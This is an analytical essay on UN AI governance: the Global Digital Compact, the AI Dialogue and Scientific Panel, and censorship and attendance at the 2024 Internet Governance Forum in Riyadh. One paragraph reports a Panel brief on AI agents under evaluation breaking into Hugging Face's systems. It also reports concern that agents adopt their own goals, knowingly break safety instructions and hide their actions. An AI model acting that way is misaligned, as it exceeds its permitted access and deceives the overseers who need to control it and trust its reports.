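The resolution does not mention the Forum. The Assembly attached the first Dialogue to the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 and the second to a UN science and technology meeting in New York in 2027. The Forum's supporters had secured its survival, which Canada had tried and failed to settle in the Compact, through the permanent mandate from WSIS+20. The Forum can therefore keep discussing AI, but its supporters failed to make it the venue for the UN's official talks on governing AI.

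Those who wanted capacity building to come first got the least. Capacity gaps are one of seven topics for the Dialogue. The Assembly encouraged UN agencies to help with training and research within their existing budgets, but it created no fund for data centres or any other purpose.

### Speed and substance

Diplomacy caused most of the delay before the UN's AI Panel reported, so the common objection that a body with 193 member states will be slow and bland is half right about speed. More than 17 months passed between governments adopting the Compact in September 2024 and the Panel's first meeting on 3 March 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The members then needed only four months to produce a preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue was due to start (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary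 report on AI governance*, 2026).

The delay was a problem because AI is advancing quickly. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the Panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled three to five times between the adoption of the Compact and the publication of the report.

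Since then the Panel has moved faster. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes a failure of basic cybersecurity. The Panel's members are more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They do not predict a severe loss of control but suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

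This covers a danger that the Riyadh Messages omit, and it isn't bland. Critics have a stronger case against the July report's definition of AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the definition doesn't mention the people who develop and train the models, apparently in an attempt to be neutral. Salvaggio thinks this undermines the report's own statement that harm comes mainly from design and deployment decisions. The need for consensus among 40 experts may have encouraged the vagueness. But Salvaggio finds the same drift in policy definitions going back to 2019, some of them written by the OECD and the EU, so the UN's universal membership can't be the whole explanation.

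Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the Panel has to balance governments' need for assessments that take account of politics with scientists' need for freedom from political influence to be credible. The September brief suggests that the members have a fair amount of freedom so far. It's too early to know whether governments will act on what the members write.

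### Who speaks and who decides

Gurumurthy thought the Compact did too little to renew governments' commitment to civil society. Fairchild feared "New Yorkification", meaning that digital policy would move from Geneva, where non-governmental groups have long taken part, to UN headquarters, where they have less access.

The 2025 resolution partly addresses both complaints. The Dialogue alternates between the two cities, and its main session is open to all stakeholders. But governments also have their own high-level segment, and only they will negotiate the common understandings, although the co-chairs must take other contributions into account.

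The Forum treats its participants more equally, but it has no such text to settle. Civil society groups therefore may not lose influence by going to the Dialogue, where they have a smaller part in a discussion that may lead to something. They would lose a lot if governments used the Dialogue as a reason to neglect the Forum, which is probably why supporters cared so much about a permanent mandate.

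### The cost of another venue

Kleinwächter warned that the growing number of AI venues could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because many developing countries can't follow them all. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and civil society groups, raised the same concern about campaigners from poorer countries, who struggle to pay for the travel and staff time. He was pleased that negotiators had removed some duplication from the Compact, though they kept the two AI bodies.

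This is the most convincing objection to the Dialogue, but it applies more strongly to the venues that poorer countries can't join. The Dialogue gives governments outside the OECD and the G7 a seat they didn't have before. They would benefit even more if some of the other venues closed, but the UN has no power to close them.

The Assembly attached the Dialogue to existing conferences, which saved delegates an extra trip. But whether poorer countries can send anyone depends on donors, whom the resolution encourages to pay for travel. Such funding paid for only 128 people from developing countries to attend the Forum's Riyadh meeting, under 2% of those who came.

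## Whether Saudi Arabia should have hosted the Forum

Some people who could afford to travel to Riyadh stayed away because they thought it was unsafe. Human rights groups had campaigned for more than a year to move the meeting elsewhere, mainly because Saudi courts had imprisoned people for social media posts. The UN organisers replied that the Forum should meet in all kinds of countries. The dispute also matters for AI governance, because the Forum's claim to a role in it depends on anyone being able to attend and criticise governments.

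### The case for Riyadh

In a story by the news service Context, which Eco-Business republished as *Cradle of freedom?*, the UN organising team defended the choice of Saudi Arabia. It said that the country had become host through a standard process and that hosting "does not equal an endorsement" of a country's policies. The team saw the meeting as a way to bring the Forum's values to countries "where challenges exist", and thought that staying out of this part of the region would be a "missed opportunity".

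It is reasonable for the UN to meet in countries with poor records on free speech, since excluding them would rule out much of the world. The argument that Saudi Arabia was chosen through the standard process is weaker. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Prioritizing Human Rights in IGF Host Selection* (2024), the IGF Secretariat says it judges facilities and conditions and rotates the meeting among regions. But the Secretariat doesn't disclose which countries applied, what criteria it used or what it agreed with the host, so outsiders can't check whether it followed the process. Critics also objected to the process itself, which they thought should include a human rights review.

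Kleinwächter thought the Riyadh meeting was a good one. In his CircleID article, he writes that "everybody could ask every question" and denies that it was a "censored IGF". He also writes that "everything was under control" and that some observers called the meeting "curated". He noticed a hierarchy of badges with a VIP class at the top, which was unusual for a Forum that is supposed to treat participants as equals. He counts 57 Riyadh Messages, the number in the December draft, so he probably wrote the article before the worst of the evidence about censorship came out in January.

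Many speakers at the closing open-microphone session thanked the Saudi government and praised how the Forum was organised, according to Digital Watch's *Open Microphone Taking Stock* (2024). Their thanks are weak evidence that the Forum was safe, because the people most worried about safety had not come.

### The campaign against it

In October 2023 the digital rights group Access Now and the APC led an open letter asking the UN to reverse its decision to hold the Forum in Saudi Arabia. Scoop's *IGF In Saudi Arabia* gives more than 45 signatories, and ALQST (2024), a Saudi human rights group based in London, later put the number above 70. The signatories argued that civil society could not take part safely in a country that persecutes women activists, silences critics and outlaws same-sex relations. They wanted human rights checks on this and future hosts, and a commitment to meet only where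 civil society can participate freely.

The UN kept the meeting in Riyadh, and campaigners turned their attention to people in Saudi prisons. Amnesty International (2024) published a joint statement on 6 September in which 40 organisations called for the release of everyone held only for expressing views online. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, presented the 100 days left before the Forum as a deadline. Amnesty also asked the organisers to get public assurances that the Saudi authorities would let all participants in and would not harass, detain or spy on them.

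In December, 21 groups said that the authorities had not met these demands. Their statement, which Human Rights Watch (2024) published, and the one from the Global Network Initiative describe several prisoners. As of that month, the cases included:

- Mohammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher. A court sentenced him to death in 2023 for posts on X and YouTube, where he had ten followers in total. In September 2024 the sentence became 30 years in prison.
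- Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student in Britain whom the authorities arrested during a visit home. She was serving 27 years for tweets supporting women's rights.
- Manahel al-Otaibi, a fitness instructor. She received 11 years after a secret trial, over posts supporting women's rights and photos of herself without an abaya, a loose robe.
- Osama Khalid, a doctor and volunteer Wikipedia administrator. He appealed against a five-year sentence and ended up with 32 years.

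The Saudi government disputes the account of al-Otaibi's case, saying that she committed "terrorist offences" unrelated to her posts. But critics say the country's anti-terrorism law is vague enough to cover ordinary posts, and outsiders can't examine the evidence because the trial was secret.

*Authoritarians Are Hijacking Global Tech Cooperation*, by the US-based group Freedom House, described hosting the Forum as an attempt to "sanitize" the Saudi government's record and gain influence over global internet rules. Motives are hard to prove, and the case against Riyadh doesn't depend on this one. Even a host with the best intentions would be a poor choice if its laws kept some of the Forum's usual participants away.

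### Staying away or taking part

Critics differed over whether to attend. Some organisations boycotted the meeting, according to Access Now's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2024* (2024). That page is for an online event where Saudi activists discussed the country's record two days before the Forum opened. The Global Network Initiative refused to travel but ran a session and took part in others. Human Rights Watch sent staff, and Amnesty had a stand. Kleinwächter lists Access Now among the groups that called for a boycott, but Access Now also organised a session.

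Beheshti and Triantafyllidi (2024) describe how RNW Media, a media development organisation, took part in the Forum in *Exploring the Future of Internet Governance at IGF 2024*. They found civil society "noticeably underrepresented" and tried to speak up for missing groups. Taking part risked making the host look tolerant, but it also tested the UN's promise of an open meeting. Most of what outsiders know about the limits on speech in Riyadh comes from critics who took part.

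### The edited workshop

On 18 December, Human Rights Watch and ALQST held a workshop on the UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly was about to adopt. The treaty requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more. The panellists feared that governments would use it to pursue critics abroad.

Joey Shea, who covers Saudi Arabia for Human Rights Watch, opened with a moment of silence and named seven people detained across the Middle East for what they had said online. An empty chair beside her was for Lina al-Hathloul of ALQST, who spoke by video. Al-Hathloul's family had been under a travel ban since 2018, and she feared she would be unable to leave Saudi Arabia if she came. She described vague Saudi laws and a watch list that the state uses to monitor the social media accounts of Saudis abroad so that it can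 act when they return.

The Forum then changed the public record of the session:

- **19 December:** The Forum removed the video from YouTube and the transcript from its website, and Human Rights Watch wrote to ask why. A new video appeared within hours, according to Middle East Eye's *UN accused of censoring criticism of Saudi Arabia at flagship internet conference*.
- **20 December:** A Forum spokesperson told Middle East Eye that there might be "several reasons" for the missing material. The spokesperson said staff would be correcting transcripts and trimming "dead space" from videos.
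- **22 December:** The Secretariat gave Human Rights Watch a different explanation. It cited the Forum's code of conduct and called the decision "non-appealable".
- **13 January 2025:** The Forum published an edited video without the detainees' names or much of what al-Hathloul had said. A notice on the screen said that the missing content had broken the code. Staff made the same cuts to the transcript.

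Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* is the source for most of this account and describes two other incidents. UN officials told Shea that the Saudi government wanted them to revoke her conference badge because of a video about al-Ghamdi that Human Rights Watch had posted on social media. They said that naming detainees in the workshop might also have broken the code, and that they would consult headquarters in New York. Shea kept the badge. At Amnesty's stand, Secretariat staff confiscated fliers about al-Otaibi and Neth Nahara, an Angolan singer detained over comments on TikTok.

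Someone also broke into the video call for Access Now's session and showed pornography. ALQST reports that this happened just after a speaker mentioned Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018. Middle East Eye reports several interruptions, only some of them after Khashoggi's name came up, which makes the timing less suspicious. Nobody has identified who did it. ALQST fairly holds the Saudi authorities responsible for security at an event they hosted, but it has not shown that they were behind the attack.

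### The Secretariat's claim of independence

The Secretariat told Human Rights Watch that it takes no directives from host governments on participation or access. The best evidence for this is that the government reportedly asked for Shea's badge and did not get it. That request concerned a video on social media, so it does not prove that the government asked for cuts to the workshop recording.

More seriously, ALQST claims the Secretariat confirmed there had been pressure to remove the recording. ALQST suspects the Saudi authorities but does not say whether the Secretariat named anyone. Even if the pressure came from the government, the Secretariat could have listened to the complaint and made its own decision.

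The Secretariat has made its position hard to believe, though. It changed its explanation within two days, allowed no appeal and did not answer questions about how it had interpreted the code. The Saudi government was paying for most of the meeting and had already complained about Shea. The most likely explanation is that UN staff made the cuts themselves but were anxious not to offend the host.

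### An uneven rule

Under the code, participants should discuss issues, not "particular actors", including governments, and should avoid personal attacks. The organisers told Context that the ban on such attacks helps people have a "safe, collegial exchange" and resembles rules at other UN meetings. Bissan Fakih, Amnesty's campaigner on Saudi Arabia, objected that it prevented her from saying that human rights had deteriorated under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman.

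Human Rights Watch says the Forum cut only references to Saudi Arabia from a transcript. That is nearly right, as shown by comparing the Internet Governance Forum's edited transcript, *The UN Cybercrime Treaty and Transnational Repression* (2024), with the uncut one in Digital Watch's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty and Transnational Repression* (2024).

| Remark in the workshop | Edited transcript |
|---|---|
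| Colombian authorities can intercept communications without a judge's prior approval | Kept |
| Iran demanded votes to remove human rights provisions from the treaty | Kept |
| Al-Hathloul's sister Loujain spent over 1,000 days in a Saudi prison | Kept |
| Saudi law allows up to five years in prison for vaguely defined harm to public order or morals | Cut |
| Saudi state television interviewed people in prison for their posts | Cut |
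| The United Arab Emirates helped Saudi Arabia to seize Loujain | Cut |
| Names of detainees, including Egyptian and Emirati bloggers | Cut |

The remarks on Colombian and Saudi law make the fairest comparison, because both describe a weakness in a country's legislation and neither attacks a person. The Forum kept the remarks on Colombian law but removed those on Saudi law. It also published a report on another workshop, *Defending Voice & Expression in Africa and the Middle East* (2024), that criticises Tunisia's cybercrime decree and Nigeria's "misuse" of its law.

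No reading of the code fits all these decisions. If it bars criticism of governments, the remarks about Iran, Tunisia and Nigeria should also have been removed, but if it bars only personal attacks, almost everything al-Hathloul said should have been kept. The confiscated fliers are a partial exception, because one of the two cases on them was Angolan.

Kleinwächter's description of the meeting as open still fits the workshop itself. Nobody stopped it, and a Saudi activist criticised the Saudi government to an audience in Riyadh. The censorship came afterwards and was not very effective, because Digital Watch had published the full remarks.

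One of the Riyadh Messages encourages people to document the harms of "authoritarian" laws and press for cybercrime laws that respect human rights. It probably didn't come from the workshop that the Forum censored, because the Secretariat builds the Messages from session takeaways and the Internet Governance Forum's (2024) page for that workshop lists none. The page has only a summary, according to which al-Hathloul described human rights "in the host country". The takeaways from the workshop on Africa and the Middle East are a closer match, because they also include a call for transparent and proportionate laws, but their wording differs from the message's. Neighbouring messages, by contrast, repeat takeaways from a judges' workshop, published in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Reports*, almost word for word. The source of the message on cybercrime laws therefore remains uncertain.

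### Who came

Critics had predicted that the venue would keep civil society away. The IGF summary report shows a large fall in civil society participation from the previous year's meeting in Kyoto, based on the figures in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Participation and Programme Statistics*.

| Share of participants | Kyoto 2023 | Riyadh 2024 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
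| Governments | 16% | 48% | +32 |
| Private sector | 37% | 25% | −12 |
| Civil society | 24% | 11% | −13 |
| Technical community | 14% | 7% | −7 |
| Women | 38% | 31% | −7 |

The summary report gives the changes in each group's share of participants as percentages, and Kleinwächter repeats that civil society participation fell by 13 percent. The fall was 13 percentage points, which is more than half of civil society's 2023 share. Applying the shares to total attendance suggests that the number of civil society participants fell by about half, from about 2,200 in 2023 to 1,100 in 2024, while the number from governments rose from about 1,500 to 4,900. The increase in government participants therefore explains only part of the fall in civil society's share.

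Fear of the Saudi authorities was probably not the only reason. Fewer company representatives and technical experts came too, although most of them had less cause to worry about arrest. This also compares Riyadh only with Kyoto, and hosts always bring in many local participants. Saudi Arabia had the most people on site, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Participation and Programme Statistics*, as Japan had the year before. Many of the additional officials were presumably Saudi, but the published figures do not break down each group by country.

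The fall in women's attendance also fits the Global Network Initiative's warning that the venue would discourage women, LGBTQ+ people, journalists and human rights defenders. In describing how the host presented the country as open, Kleinwächter noted that a third of participants were women. That proportion was lower than in Kyoto.

Supporters of the venue have a better argument about developing countries, but the attendance figures only partly support it. Kleinwächter reports a substantial increase in participants from the Global South, who were in the majority. Africa's share rose from 8% to 11%, but Latin America and the Caribbean's fell from 7% to 2%. Asia-Pacific, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, was the largest group at both meetings. Replacing Japanese participants with Saudi ones increases the Global South's share, but Saudi Arabia is a rich country, and its officials can't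 represent people from poor ones.

### Choosing future hosts

Most of these objections did not apply to the 2025 meeting, which Norway hosted, but that did not change how the UN chooses hosts. The Global Network Initiative wanted the Secretariat to publish more about its decisions, show draft host agreements to the Multistakeholder Advisory Group and examine each candidate's human rights record. Human Rights Watch proposed a stricter rule that would bar a country from hosting unless it guaranteed that everyone could take part freely.

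Either reform could leave the Forum short of hosts. The Global Network Initiative acknowledges that the UN's limited funding already restricts the number of candidates, and a human rights review has little effect if only one government offers to pay. The Forum's mandate is now permanent, so this problem will persist. The change also weakened the critics' bargaining position, because Human Rights Watch had used the approaching renewal of the mandate to press for better protection of civil society.

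Changing the code of conduct would be easier and would help wherever the Forum meets. The code could state whether participants may criticise governments, and it could require the Secretariat to give reasons when it removes material and to let someone outside the Secretariat hear appeals.

Riyadh would still not have been safe for al-Hathloul, which is the main weakness in the UN's case for holding the Forum there. A Forum in a country with a poor record is most useful if that country's own critics can attend. Middle East Eye describes al-Hathloul as one of the few Saudi civil society leaders, if not the only one, to speak at the meeting, and she had to speak from abroad.
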